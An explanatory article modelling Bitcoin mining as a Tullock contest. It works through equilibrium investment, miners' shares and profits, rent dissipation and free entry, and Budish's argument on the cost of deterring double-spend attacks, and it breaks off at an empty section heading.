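# Tullock contests in mining: how much miners invest, when overinvestment is unprofitable, and how investment interacts with pricing

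## What is a Tullock contest, and why is mining one?

A Tullock contest is a game in which players spend resources to win a prize of fixed size, and each player's chance of winning depends on its share of the total spending. Players bear their own costs even if they win nothing. The American economist Gordon Tullock set out the game in 1980 to study competition for political favours. Bitcoin mining fits it unusually closely because miners buy computing power, the network pays out a nearly fixed reward about every ten minutes, and over time each miner collects a share of the rewards equal to its share of the computing power. Economists can use the model to work out how much computing power miners will buy and what a miner loses by buying more than that. If they add a second decision, the price of space in the ledger, they can also work out when a large miner could recover that loss by charging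 users more.

### Tullock's problem

Tullock came to contests through a puzzle about monopoly. In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger estimated the welfare loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.1 per cent of gross national product. Charles Rowley, in his introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), recalls that Tullock instinctively distrusted the figure, then looked for the reason. The result was *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), which opens with the awkward fact that economists kept finding tiny costs for practices they normally deplore.

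Estimates like Harberger's counted the trades that a monopolist's high price prevents, but left out the monopolist's extra profit, treating it as a transfer from customers to owners. Tullock replied that people will spend money to get and keep a monopoly worth having. Hillman and Long (2017), in *The social cost of contestable benefits*, explain this using theft, the last word of Tullock's title. A theft leaves total income unchanged, but would-be thieves use time and equipment before anyone knows which of them will succeed, and society loses what those resources could otherwise have produced. Anne Krueger named this behaviour "rent seeking" in 1974. A rent, in this sense, is a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide.

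In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2001), Tullock argued that rivals seeking a rent, such as a favour worth a million, may not spend its full value between them. This is because the average cost of seeking a rent can differ from the marginal cost, which is the cost of a little more effort. Working out how much they would spend required a precisely defined game.

### The rules of the game

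The easiest version to picture is a raffle, an example Tullock used in later work. Players buy as many tickets as they like, and one ticket drawn at random wins a prize whose value everyone knows in advance. Nobody gets a refund. A player who holds 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 per cent chance of winning.

The 1980 game is slightly more general. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, restate it for two people who bid for a political favour, with an exponent on each bid. For any number of players, and in the notation of mining, player i receives the share

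x_i = q_i^α / Σ_j q_j^α

of a prize Y, where q_i is the player's investment. If one unit of investment costs the player c_i, its profit is Y·x_i − c_i·q_i. The exponent α measures decisiveness. At α = 1 a player's share of the prize is simply its share of total investment; above 1, size earns a more than proportional reward. The share can be a literal slice of the prize or a probability of winning all of it. A risk-neutral player, one who cares only about the average outcome, treats the two alike.

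The formula is undefined if nobody invests, so authors add a rule for that case. *That's the ticket* (Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy, 2019) gives every player an equal chance, while other versions of the model give everyone nothing. The choice hardly matters, because any player could take the whole prize with a tiny investment if nobody else invested.

Everyone also pays in an all-pay auction, but the highest bid always wins. The Cato Institute's *Rent Seeking 101* describes a classroom version in which a teacher offers 100 dollars to the student who bids most and keeps every bid. A student who bids 30 dollars against a rival's 31 loses both the prize and the money. The teacher wrongly calls this a "Tullock lottery". In a Tullock contest with α = 1, the 30-dollar student would still have a 49 per cent chance of winning (30/61). With α = 100, the chance drops below 4 per cent. With an infinite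 α, it falls to zero and, as Baye and colleagues show, the game becomes the all-pay auction. They add that politicians might not simply favour the highest bidder, because they may have other considerations or be unable to compare the bids exactly.

Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2025), in *Tullock Contests in the Wild*, class the Tullock contest as a kind of all-pay auction, because losers pay too. For miners, though, Tullock's rule is very different from a winner-take-all rule. With α = 1, an operation slightly smaller than the leader's earns slightly less than the leader, whereas under winner-take-all it would earn nothing.

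### From hashes to shares

Bitcoin keeps a public ledger of transactions, and miners extend it one batch, or block, at a time. To add a block, a miner must find an input that a hash function (a calculation with a random-looking output) turns into a number below a set threshold. As far as anyone knows, no method beats guessing, so miners run specialised machines that try one candidate after another. A miner's spending on hardware and electricity buys hashrate, the number of tries per second.

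Each try has a tiny, independent chance of success, so past failures bring a miner no closer to success. Levy, Weinberg and Zhou (2025), in *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users*, put the chance at roughly 2^−78, so a block takes about 3 × 10^23 tries on average across the network.

Every hash is equally likely to succeed, so a miner's probability of finding the next block equals its share of the hashes that the network computes. A miner that makes 30 of every 100 hashes finds the next block with probability 30 per cent.

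Dimitri (2017), in *Bitcoin Mining as a Contest*, reaches the same ratio through waiting times. Write h_i for miner i's hashrate and D for the difficulty, the average number of hashes that a block requires. The time miner i needs to find a block then follows an exponential distribution with rate λ_i = h_i/D. To win the race at time t, miner i must succeed at t while every rival is still searching. Adding up over all possible times gives

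∫ λ_i · e^(−(λ_1 + … + λ_n)t) dt = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j = h_i / Σ_j h_j,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The difficulty cancels. What remains is Tullock's formula with α = 1, and here the exponent comes from the arithmetic of independent trials; nobody had to assume it.

A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its speed only if the search space is too big to exhaust. *The Matthew Effect in Computation Contests* (2019) considers players who each work through a set of candidates in random order, and treats proportionality as an open question. If two miners search a finite list with a single solution, neither repeats a candidate, and one is twice as fast as the other, the faster miner wins three races in four instead of two in three, because it eliminates wrong answers sooner. Bitcoin's hash domain has 2^256 elements. Each miner samples a negligible fraction of it, as *Entropy-Based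 Evidence for Bitcoin's Discrete Time Mechanism* (2026) points out, so this extra advantage vanishes.

### Why more computing power does not enlarge the prize

For mining to be a Tullock contest, miners must receive proportional shares of a prize that stays the same size when they invest more. Without some adjustment, the prize would grow, because doubling the network's hashrate would make blocks arrive twice as fast, and each block comes with its own payment.

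Difficulty adjustment removes this effect. The software resets the difficulty every 2016 blocks, a schedule that *Analysis of Difficulty Control in Bitcoin and Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2018) examines. The puzzle gets harder if blocks have come faster than one every ten minutes and easier if they have come more slowly. If total hashrate doubles, each hash ends up half as likely to find a block, and the network finds as many blocks per day as before. A miner that did not add hashrate then earns half as much as before, while one that doubled its hashrate earns the same but pays twice as much to do so. Extra computing power therefore shifts the reward between miners without increasing the total.

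Difficulty adjusts with a lag. Suppose hashrate rises by 10 per cent just after a reset. Blocks then arrive about every 9.1 minutes, so the next 2016 take 12.7 days instead of 14, and the network pays out more per day during that period. The fixed prize is therefore an approximation, which is more accurate over months than over a single fortnight.

The prize is a block reward from the protocol, currently 3.125 bitcoins per block and halving every four years, plus the fees users pay to have their transactions included. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, take the value of this prize as given. They do so partly because fees had been trivial compared with the block reward for most of Bitcoin's history, and partly because earlier work had found that equilibrium fees depend on users' demand and the network's capacity, not on how much miners invest. Levy and colleagues drop this assumption.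 In their model, miners first win block space through the contest and then choose a price for it.

Mining alone brings erratic income, so many miners join pools, which combine their hashrate and split the rewards. A miner with a thousandth of the total hashrate averages about one block a week but finds none in more than a third of weeks. Apart from the pool's fees, pooling smooths income without changing its average, so the player in the contest is still the owner who decides how much hardware to run.

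Arnosti and Weinberg call their model of mining "formally identical" to Tullock's. The exponent is 1 when investment is measured in hashes, but it can exceed 1 when investment is measured in dollars, because a large miner that pays less per unit for power and cooling gets more hashes from each extra dollar than a small one does. They analyse that case separately.

### Best responses and equilibrium

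What a hash is worth depends on how many hashes everyone else computes, so no miner can choose its investment in isolation. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010), a set of exercises on Tullock's arithmetic, makes this its central point with two identical ticket buyers, Alan and Bob. Let them compete for a prize of 100, with tickets at 1 each and α = 1, and suppose that Bob buys 25. Alan's options look like this:

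| Alan's tickets | Alan's expected reward | Reward added by the last 5 tickets | Alan's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 28.6 | 11.9 | 18.6 |
| 15 | 37.5 | 8.9 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 44.4 | 6.9 | 24.4 |
| 25 | 50.0 | 5.6 | 25.0 |
| 30 | 54.5 | 4.5 | 24.5 |

The third column shows Alan's marginal return, the extra reward from a little more investment, which falls from each row to the next. Alan's reward is therefore concave in investment, meaning that it keeps rising but less and less steeply. Each batch of 5 tickets costs 5, so Alan gains by buying the batch that brings 5.6 but would lose by buying the next, which brings 4.5. Twenty-five tickets is Alan's best response to Bob's 25, the choice that earns Alan the most given what Bob does.

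For any miner at α = 1, the marginal return is

Y · (1 − x_i) / Σ_j q_j.

The gain from further investment falls as the miner grows, because total investment in the denominator rises and the part of the prize still going to rivals, 1 − x_i, shrinks. New machines take some of their winnings from the miner's own older machines, so a miner that already held all the computing power would gain nothing from buying more.

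A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own. Alan and Bob face the same costs, so 25 is also Bob's best response to 25, and the pair (25, 25) is an equilibrium. The pair (24, 16) is not an equilibrium because, although Alan's 24 is the best response to 16, Bob could raise his profit from 24 to 26 by buying 25 tickets instead. Players can sometimes earn more outside equilibrium. With 5 tickets each, Alan and Bob would each earn 45 instead of 25, but each would then want to buy more.

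### Three miners

Costs differ in real mining, mostly because electricity prices do. A small example with unequal costs is enough to bring out most of what the theory has to offer. Three miners compete for a prize of 100 per period, with α = 1. Miner 1 pays 0.8 for each unit of computing power, perhaps because it sits beside an underused hydroelectric plant, and miners 2 and 3 pay 1. Their profits are

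- miner 1: 100 · q_1/(q_1 + q_2 + q_3) − 0.8 · q_1
- miner 2: 100 · q_2/(q_1 + q_2 + q_3) − q_2
- miner 3: 100 · q_3/(q_1 + q_2 + q_3) − q_3

The unit cost covers running the hardware for the period. Dimitri counts mainly energy and takes the machines as given, while Levy and colleagues include operations and hardware depreciation. The miners choose their investments at the same time, and each knows the others' costs. This knowledge of costs is a strong assumption, but Dimitri thinks it tolerable because few miners are large enough to matter and they can make reasonable guesses about one another. Total investment is easier to observe than costs. *Targeted Nakamoto* (2024) estimates the network's hashrate from only the difficulty and the time between blocks, which are both public.

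Suppose each of the three miners starts with 20 units and so receives a third of the prize, 33.3. Miner 1 pays 16 and keeps 17.3, while miners 2 and 3 each pay 20 and keep 13.3. Each miner's marginal return is 100 × (2/3)/60, or about 1.11 per unit. This is more than the unit cost of 0.8 for miner 1 and 1 for miners 2 and 3, so all three want to expand, and miner 1 has the most to gain.

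## How much do miners invest in equilibrium?

Each active miner stops buying computing power when the next unit would earn exactly what that miner pays for it. Applying this condition to all three miners at once determines which of them mine, how much computing power they buy and what they earn.

### Solving for everyone at once

Write S for total investment, the sum of all the q_j. Miner i's profit is

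Y · q_i/S − c_i · q_i.

Since S includes q_i, an extra unit raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Differentiating with respect to q_i gives

Y/S − Y · q_i/S² − c_i.

Here Y/S is what every unit of computing power in the network earns, Y · q_i/S² is the reward that the miner's existing units lose to the new one, and c_i is the cost of the new unit. For a miner that invests anything, the whole expression must equal zero in equilibrium. Since q_i/S is the miner's share x_i, this means

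x_i = 1 − c_i · S/Y.

If c_i is at least Y/S, the right-hand side is zero or negative. The miner then buys nothing, because even its first unit would earn no more than it costs. Both cases fit into one formula, x_i = max(0, 1 − c_i · S/Y). Arnosti and Weinberg use the concavity of each miner's profit to prove that any investments satisfying this formula for every miner form an equilibrium.

Every share now depends on a single unknown, S. It is convenient to replace it with c* = Y/S, the reward per unit of computing power. The shares must add up to 1, so

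Σ max(0, 1 − c_i/c*) = 1.

This equation has exactly one solution. Number the miners from cheapest to dearest and try c* = c_2. Only miner 1 then has a positive share, and the sum is 1 − c_1/c_2, which is less than 1. As c* rises from there, the sum climbs steadily towards n, the number of miners, and passes 1 once on the way. With c* in hand, the rest follows:

- miner i's share is x_i = max(0, 1 − c_i/c*)
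- total investment is Y/c*
- miner i's investment is q_i = x_i · Y/c*

A miner invests if and only if its unit cost is below the participation threshold c*. Because c* is always above c_2, at least two miners invest.

Garimidi and colleagues mistakenly write 1/c_i instead of 1/c* in their investment formula. Investments calculated with 1/c_i would not produce the shares they give alongside it.

The method works because a miner's payoff depends on its rivals' investments only through total investment. One can find the share of the total that each miner would want at a given total, then find the total at which those shares add up to 1, instead of solving n best responses together. Cornes and Hartley (2001) call the function that gives a player's share at each total a "share function" and apply it to a much wider class of contests.

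### Why somebody always mines

The miners cannot all invest nothing in equilibrium, because any one of them could then take the whole prize with a tiny amount of computing power. Even if everyone has an equal chance of winning when nobody invests, miner 2 in the three-miner example could raise its expected reward from 33.3 to 100 by spending 0.01. Corchón makes the same argument in *The theory of contests* for a general class of contests in which a small effort costs close to nothing.

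There is also no equilibrium with a single active miner. Arnosti and Weinberg note that a miner with no rivals could always halve its investment and still receive the whole reward, so no level of investment is best. Dimitri takes a more practical approach and has a lone miner invest just enough to mine successfully, but any other miner could then enter at a profit.

### The three miners' equilibrium

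Suppose that all three miners are active. Their unit costs of 0.8, 1 and 1 add up to 2.8, and the equation for the threshold becomes

3 − 2.8/c* = 1,

so c* = 1.4. All three costs are below 1.4, which confirms that all three miners invest. Total investment is 100/1.4, or about 71.4 units, up from the 60 units at which they started.

| | Unit cost | Share | Units bought | Spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
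| Miner 1 | 0.8 | 42.9% | 30.6 | 24.5 | 18.4 |
| Miner 2 | 1 | 28.6% | 20.4 | 20.4 | 8.2 |
| Miner 3 | 1 | 28.6% | 20.4 | 20.4 | 8.2 |

We can check the answer with the marginal return, Y(1 − x_i)/S, which equals 1.4 × (1 − x_i). This is 1.4 × 0.571 = 0.8 for miner 1 and 1.4 × 0.714 = 1 for the other two. Each return equals that miner's unit cost, so no miner gains by buying a little more or a little less.

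Miner 1 accounts for almost all of the expansion from 60 units, adding 10.6 units while the others add 0.4 each. Its profit rises only from 17.3 to 18.4, because the extra units lower the earnings of the 20 it already had. The profits of miners 2 and 3 fall from 13.3 to 8.2, although their own investment hardly changes.

With a 20 per cent cost advantage, miner 1 has 50 per cent more computing power than either rival and makes 2.25 times the profit. Each unit of computing power earns 1.4, which leaves a profit of 0.6 for miner 1 and 0.4 for each rival. Miner 1 therefore makes 1.5 times the profit per unit on 1.5 times as many units, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

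### Profit is the square of the share

The same calculation works for any number of miners. An active miner clears c* − c_i on each unit, which the share formula turns into c* · x_i. Multiplying by the number of units, x_i · Y/c*, gives

profit = Y · x_i².

In Dimitri's analysis, a miner's equilibrium profit is the prize multiplied by the square of the miner's share of computing power. A miner with 30 per cent of the computing power receives 30 per cent of the prize, spends 70 per cent of that on costs and keeps the rest, which is 9 per cent of the prize. A miner with a 1 per cent share keeps 1 per cent of what it receives, or a ten-thousandth of the prize.

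Large miners earn more profit per unit because they limit their investment more. A miner with a tiny share can ignore how a new machine reduces the reward to its existing ones, so it buys machines until the cost per unit almost equals the reward per unit. A larger miner bears more of that loss, so it stops buying while the average unit still earns well above its cost. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021), which solves a related model of mining, also finds that a miner's marginal gain in equilibrium is smaller than the reward per hash.

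Subtracting profit from reward gives the miner's spending, Y · x_i(1 − x_i). This is largest when the share is one half, so no miner spends more than a quarter of the prize. Alan and Bob reached that limit when they each spent 25 to compete for 100, and miner 1 is just below it at 24.5.

If n miners all have the same unit cost c, the threshold is c* = nc/(n − 1) and everyone has a share of 1/n. Each miner then spends

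Y(n − 1)/n²

and earns a profit of Y/n². With a prize of 100, the figures are:

| Number of identical miners | Spending per miner | Profit per miner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Neither formula contains the unit cost, so lower costs raise a miner's profit only if they give it an advantage over its rivals. If new machines halve the cost of a hash for every miner, each buys twice as many hashes, spends the same amount and earns the same profit.

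Such an advantage raises a miner's profit by more than the saving on its bill. Suppose that all three miners in the example had a unit cost of 1. Each would spend 22.2 and make a profit of 11.1. If miner 1 then found power that cut its unit cost to 0.8, running the same machines would cost it 4.4 less. But its equilibrium profit would rise by 7.3, to 18.4, because it would also expand while its rivals each cut back from 22.2 units to 20.4.

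### Who takes part

Suppose a fourth miner considers joining the three. The threshold for joining is the 1.4 that the network pays per unit, so a miner with a unit cost of 1.5 stays out. A miner with a unit cost of 1.3 joins, which lowers the threshold to 4.1/3, or about 1.37. The new miner has 4.9 per cent of the computing power, spends 4.6 and earns a profit of 0.24. Miner 1's profit falls from 18.4 to 17.2.

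With more miners, one can find c* by admitting them in order of cost. After admitting the k cheapest, one divides the sum of their costs by k − 1 and compares the result with the next miner's cost. If that cost is below this result, one admits the miner and repeats the calculation. Otherwise the list is complete, and the last result is c*. The active miners are therefore the cheapest ones, and among them a lower cost means a larger hashrate, as *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* also finds.

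The prize does not enter this procedure anywhere. In Dimitri's version, the condition for miner i to be active is

C − (n − 1)c_i > 0,

where n is the number of active miners and C is the sum of their unit costs. This is the same as c_i < c*, since c* = C/(n − 1). Dimitri concludes that any positive reward attracts the same miners, and that its size affects only how much computing power they use. If the prize in the three-miner example doubled to 200, each miner would double its investment and its profit, and the shares would stay at 42.9, 28.6 and 28.6 per cent. A miner with a unit cost of 1.5 would still stay out, because the incumbents' expansion would hold the reward per unit at 1.4.

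The same holds in reverse when the prize shrinks, as when Bitcoin's block reward halves. Right after a cut from 100 to 50, with 71.4 units still running, each unit would earn 0.7, and all three miners would lose money. In the new equilibrium they run half as many units, the reward per unit is back at 1.4, and all three are still mining. A fall in the price of bitcoin has much the same effect. Dimitri measures costs in bitcoins, so a lower exchange rate raises everyone's unit cost by the same proportion and leaves relative costs unchanged.

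This depends on costs being proportional to investment. Suppose the fourth miner, with its unit cost of 1.3, had to pay a fixed rent of 0.2 per period to mine. With a prize of 100, its profit before rent would be 0.24, which would cover the rent. With a prize of 50, that profit would be 0.12 and the miner would leave. Fixed costs like this can therefore make entry depend on the size of the reward, and they affect small miners first.

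Dimitri also considers miners that leave for a better return elsewhere. A miner's rate of return on its spending is (c* − c_i)/c_i, which is 75 per cent for miner 1 in the three-miner equilibrium and 40 per cent for the other two. The fourth miner earns about 5 per cent once it has joined, so it would quit if it could earn 6 per cent in another business. The size of the prize again makes no difference, because it does not appear in the rate of return.

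### Driving a rival out

A miner that cuts its own cost lowers the threshold, which can leave other miners' costs above it. Dimitri's example has three miners with unit costs of 3, 4 and 5. The threshold is 12/2 = 6, so all three are active, with shares of one half, one third and one sixth. With a prize of 100, the lowest-cost miner makes a profit of 25.

Now suppose miner 1 cuts its unit cost from 3 to 0.5. If all three miners stayed, the threshold would be 9.5/2 = 4.75, which is below miner 3's cost of 5, so miner 3 leaves. With two miners left, the threshold is 4.5. Miner 1 holds eight ninths of the computing power and earns 79, so it would pay up to 54 per period for the improvement. Total computing power rises by a third even though miner 3 has left, because miner 1's hashes are so much cheaper.

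Miner 1 cannot drive out miner 2 in this way. With only two active miners, the threshold is the sum of their costs, c_1 + c_2, which is always higher than either cost alone. Miner 2's share is c_1/(c_1 + c_2), which shrinks as miner 1 gets more efficient but never reaches zero. Dimitri takes this as a sign that mining has built-in protection against monopoly.

This protection is weak because, as Dimitri also points out, if only two miners remain and their costs differ, one of them must hold more than half of the computing power. Arnosti and Weinberg warn that miners who control a majority could in principle freeze a user's funds or erase past transactions from the record. A rival with a ninth of the hashrate would do little to prevent this.

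### Small cost differences, large shares

Economists had studied contests between unequal players long before Bitcoin. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) models lobbyists who value the same political favour differently and finds that those who value it least tend to stay out. It uses this result to explain why few parties actively compete for political influence. *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) derives an equilibrium for any number of players who differ in how much they value the prize or in their ability to win it.

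These results carry over to miners because a lower cost has the same effect on behaviour as a higher valuation. Dividing miner i's profit by c_i gives (Y/c_i) · x_i − q_i, which is maximised by the same investment as the original profit. Miner 1, with a unit cost of 0.8 and a prize of 100, therefore invests as if its unit cost were 1 and the prize were worth 125. Garimidi and colleagues state this equivalence for Tullock contests in general.

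Arnosti and Weinberg acknowledge that one of Hillman and Riley's propositions is close to their own theorem. What they add is an explicit formula for each miner's share, and with it a simple bound on concentration. If miner i is active, then miner j has a share of at least

1 − c_j/c_i.

The bound holds because miner j's share is at least 1 − c_j/c*, and c* is higher than c_i whenever miner i is active. Miner j's share is therefore more than 1 − c_j/c_i. If an active miner's cost is 20 per cent higher than miner j's, miner j has at least 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17 per cent, of the network's computing power. If miner j's cost is 20 per cent below the active miner's, the bound is 20 per cent. The bound does not depend on the number of other miners.

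The bound is often loose. In the three-miner example, it guarantees miner 1 a share of at least 20 per cent, but the actual share is 42.9 per cent.

By the same reasoning, a miner invests only if the percentages by which its cheaper rivals' costs are below its own add up to less than 100. In an example from Arnosti and Weinberg, a miner has three rivals whose costs are 20 per cent lower and five whose costs are 10 per cent lower. The total is 110, so the miner stays out, even though no single rival has a large cost advantage.

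Their main example has unit costs of c_i = i/(i + 1), which means 1/2 for the first miner, 2/3 for the second, 3/4 for the third and so on. However long the list, nobody's cost is as much as twice the cheapest miner's. The threshold comes out at about 0.88, between the seventh miner's cost of 0.875 and the eighth's of 0.889, so only seven miners take part:

| Miner | Unit cost | Share | Profit, as a percentage of the prize |
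|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 43.2% | 18.7 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 24.3% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 14.8% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 5.3% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 2.6% | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.6% | 0.004 |

The first two miners together hold more than two thirds of the computing power. The eighth miner pays only 1.6 per cent more per unit than the seventh but stays out, as would any number of other miners with higher costs.

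The number of active miners can be a misleading measure of how concentrated mining is. In another of Arnosti and Weinberg's examples, the unit costs are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 1. The threshold is above 1, so every miner takes part, however many there are. Yet the first miner always has at least half the computing power, and the first two have at least three quarters.

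Each miner's equilibrium share depends only on all miners' unit costs, not on the size of the prize. Levy and colleagues rely on this when they let miners set prices. A higher price for block space enlarges the prize and leads miners to buy more computing power, but it doesn't change their equilibrium shares.

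## How much of the reward is spent on winning it?

In equilibrium, the three miners spend 24.5, 20.4 and 20.4, or 65.3 in total, to compete for a prize of 100. Rent dissipation is the fraction of a prize that competitors spend trying to win it. With α = 1, this fraction depends only on how evenly the miners share the computing power. If anyone can enter, it can reach 100 per cent. Economists disagree about whether society gets anything in return for this spending.

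### Spending and concentration

Each active miner spends Y · x_i(1 − x_i). Since the shares add up to 1, total spending is

Σ Y · x_i(1 − x_i) = Y(1 − Σ x_i²).

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration. It equals 1 if one firm has the whole market and 1/n if n firms split it equally. Rent dissipation, the fraction of the prize spent on winning it, is one minus this index. The three miners' shares are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, so the index is 17/49, or 0.347. Together they spend 65.3 per cent of the prize and keep the other 34.7 per cent as profit.

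For n identical miners, dissipation is (n − 1)/n. Together, two miners spend half the prize, ten spend 90 per cent and a hundred spend 99 per cent. Hillman and Long give the same formula for lobbyists who all value a favour equally. In equilibrium, total spending approaches the prize as the number of players grows but never exceeds it. People in experiments often spend more. Raising α above 1 also increases spending, as long as a pure equilibrium (one definite choice per player) exists.

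For a given number of active miners, total spending is highest when their shares are equal. The seven active miners of unequal size in the earlier example spend 72.1 per cent of the prize, while seven identical miners would spend 85.7 per cent.

### Why unequal costs leave a profit

One might expect that enough new entrants would compete away all profit. They do so only if they can mine as cheaply as the miners already there. Suppose miner 1 still pays 0.8 per unit but faces more and more rivals that pay 1:

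| Rivals | Miner 1's share | Miner 1's profit | Rivals' combined profit | Prize spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4 | 16.3 | 65.3% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 6.7 | 5.5 | 87.8% |
| 100 | 20.6% | 4.3 | 0.6 | 95.1% |
| No limit | 20% | 4 | 0 | 96% |

Rivals stop adding computing power when the reward per unit falls to their cost of 1, so they cannot push the reward any lower. At that point the network has 100 units. Miner 1 owns 20 of them and makes a profit of 0.2 on each, or 4 in total, no matter how many rivals enter.

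When costs differ more widely, miners keep more of the prize as profit. If their unit costs are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, total spending approaches only two thirds of the prize as more miners join. The miner with the lowest cost alone keeps at least a quarter of the prize.

Most potential players may never enter the contest. Arnosti and Weinberg cite a 1995 result by the economist Mark Gradstein, who assumed that each potential player's cost is random. As the number of potential players grows, the fraction who enter falls towards zero.

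### Free entry with a fixed cost

Now suppose that all miners have the same unit cost but each must also pay a fixed cost F per period to mine at all, perhaps for a building and a grid connection. Each of n entrants earns Y/n² before paying F. Further miners enter as long as this profit would cover the fixed cost, so entry stops near

n = √(Y/F).

With a prize of Y = 100 and an entry cost of F = 1, ten miners enter. Each receives 10, spends 9 on computing power and 1 on entry, and makes no profit. An eleventh miner would reduce everyone's profit before the entry cost to 100/121, or 0.83, which is less than the cost of entry, so it stays out. Together the ten miners spend 90 on computing power and 10 on entry, which uses up the whole prize.

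Miners spend the whole reward whenever √(Y/F) is a whole number, with Y − Y/n going to computing power and nF = Y/n to entry. Otherwise a little profit remains, because one more miner would make a loss by entering. If Y is 100 and F is 20, for example, only two miners enter and each keeps 5. Less profit is left over when there are many miners.

Lowering the entry cost F does not reduce total spending in this model. If F falls from 1 to 0.01, the number of miners rises from 10 to 100, and together they spend 99 on computing power and 1 on entry. If F rises to 25, only two miners remain, and together they spend 50 on computing power and 50 on entry. Total spending is 100 in all these cases.

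A larger prize attracts more miners. With F = 1, a prize of 400 would bring in twenty instead of ten.

### Posner's assumption

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, used full dissipation to measure the cost of monopoly. He assumed that firms compete for monopolies until the expected profit from getting one is zero, and that the resources they use to compete have a constant cost. Their total spending then equals the value of the monopoly, so an economist who knows that value doesn't need to observe the spending.

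Harberger estimated that monopolists charged about 6 per cent more than the competitive price, and that the loss from the trades this prevented was 0.1 per cent of gross national product. Posner calculated from these figures that the monopolists' extra profit was about 33 times that loss. Counting the profit as a cost, as the assumption requires, raises the total to 3.4 per cent. Posner did not trust this number either, because Harberger had inferred the price increases from high rates of profit. If firms spend the whole value of a monopoly on getting it, their profits should look normal once their accounts include that spending.

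In Posner's main illustration, ten firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth 1 million dollars, and each spends 100,000 dollars trying to get it. In a Tullock contest with α = 1, each would spend only 90,000. Posner also describes the firms as spending until the last dollar adds one dollar of expected value, but meeting that condition does not make their profit zero. The ten Tullock players meet it too, yet their expected return averages 1.11 dollars per dollar spent. Tullock pointed out this gap between average and marginal cost in 1980.

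Free entry can close the gap. If each firm must pay a fixed 10,000 dollars to take part, ten firms enter, and each spends another 90,000 on the contest. Posner's figure is then correct, but it depends on free entry by firms with no advantage over one another.

Rogerson (1979), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (the same main title as Posner's paper), examines what happens when some firms have an advantage. Firms better placed than the last entrant earn profits, so they don't spend that part of the rent on winning it. One source of advantage is a lower fixed cost. If one of the ten miners already owned a suitable building and paid only 0.4 to enter instead of 1, it would keep 0.6 per period. Another source is incumbency, as when a government periodically reassigns a franchise and the current holder has an edge at the next hearing.

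Part of what miners spend may be profit for their suppliers rather than a cost to society. Posner notes that this happens when the resources used in a contest get more expensive as demand for them rises. In mining, the suppliers could be chip makers or the owners of well-placed power plants. If miners bid up the price of a chip from 1,000 to 1,500 dollars while its production cost stays the same, the extra 500 is a transfer to its maker. When the prize is fully dissipated, its value is therefore only an upper limit on the resources used.

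### Is the spending wasted?

Posner considered resources spent on obtaining a monopoly "socially wasted", because they only determine who receives the money. But he allowed for exceptions. When American regulators held air fares above cost, airlines competed by improving their service until the extra profit was gone. Passengers valued the better service, though at less than it cost. Spending to win a patent monopoly may also be worthwhile, because it produces inventions, if an ordinary market would produce too few. Whether mining is an exception depends on whether the network needs all those hashes for anything besides choosing who gets paid.

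Ma, Gans and Tourky (2018), in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, doubt that it does. In their model, identical miners choose their technology, and the first to complete a required number of computations wins the reward. If entry is free, N miners enter until each one's expected reward, P/N, equals its cost, c(x). Multiplying by N gives

N · c(x) = P.

Total cost therefore equals the prize. Difficulty adjustment does not change this, because it only controls how long a block takes. If the protocol cut the target time from 600 seconds to 300 and kept the same reward per block, miners would use twice as many resources.

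In their race, unlike in Bitcoin, each computation brings a miner closer to winning. The result still holds for Bitcoin if miners are identical, with equal chances of winning and zero profit. Miners with lower costs than others would keep some of the prize.

Ma and colleagues compare free entry with a network run by one miner. With no rivals, that miner would do the least computing the protocol allows, and the difficulty would fall to match. They write that the network could then run on a laptop instead of costing billions of dollars a year. They conclude that the spending is likely to be wasteful unless competition has clear benefits, and suggest allowing only as many miners as the network's integrity requires. They don't say how many that is, because their model does not include security.

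In *Trust at Scale* (2024), the economist Eric Budish starts from the same zero-profit condition, citing Ma and colleagues among its sources, and asks what would stop someone from attacking the ledger. An attacker with more computing power than all the honest miners could pay for goods in bitcoin, wait for delivery, and then build a longer version of the ledger that leaves the payment out. The network would accept the longer version, and the attacker could spend the same coins again.

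Let a period be the time of one block, so that honest miners spend Y per block. Suppose an attacker runs A times their computing power, with A above 1, for t periods. If it has the same costs as they do, the attack costs A · t · Y. This exceeds V, the value of a successful attack, only if

Y > V/(A · t).

For example, an attacker that runs 1.5 times the honest miners' computing power for ten blocks pays 15 times the reward for one block. A reward of 100 therefore deters attacks worth up to 1,500. The network would have to pay 10,000 per block to deter an attack worth 150,000.

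The network has to keep paying this amount for every block, even if nobody attacks, because last year's computing does nothing to protect today's payments. Budish compares this with a bank that relies entirely on guards at the door. An ordinary bank needs fewer guards because it can call the police, who also protect many other places, and because courts can punish robbers afterwards. Bitcoin has no such help, so its security cost grows in proportion to what an attacker could gain. In some of Budish's scenarios, in which the system becomes a major part of world finance, the cost exceeds world GDP.

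### What incomplete dissipation does to security

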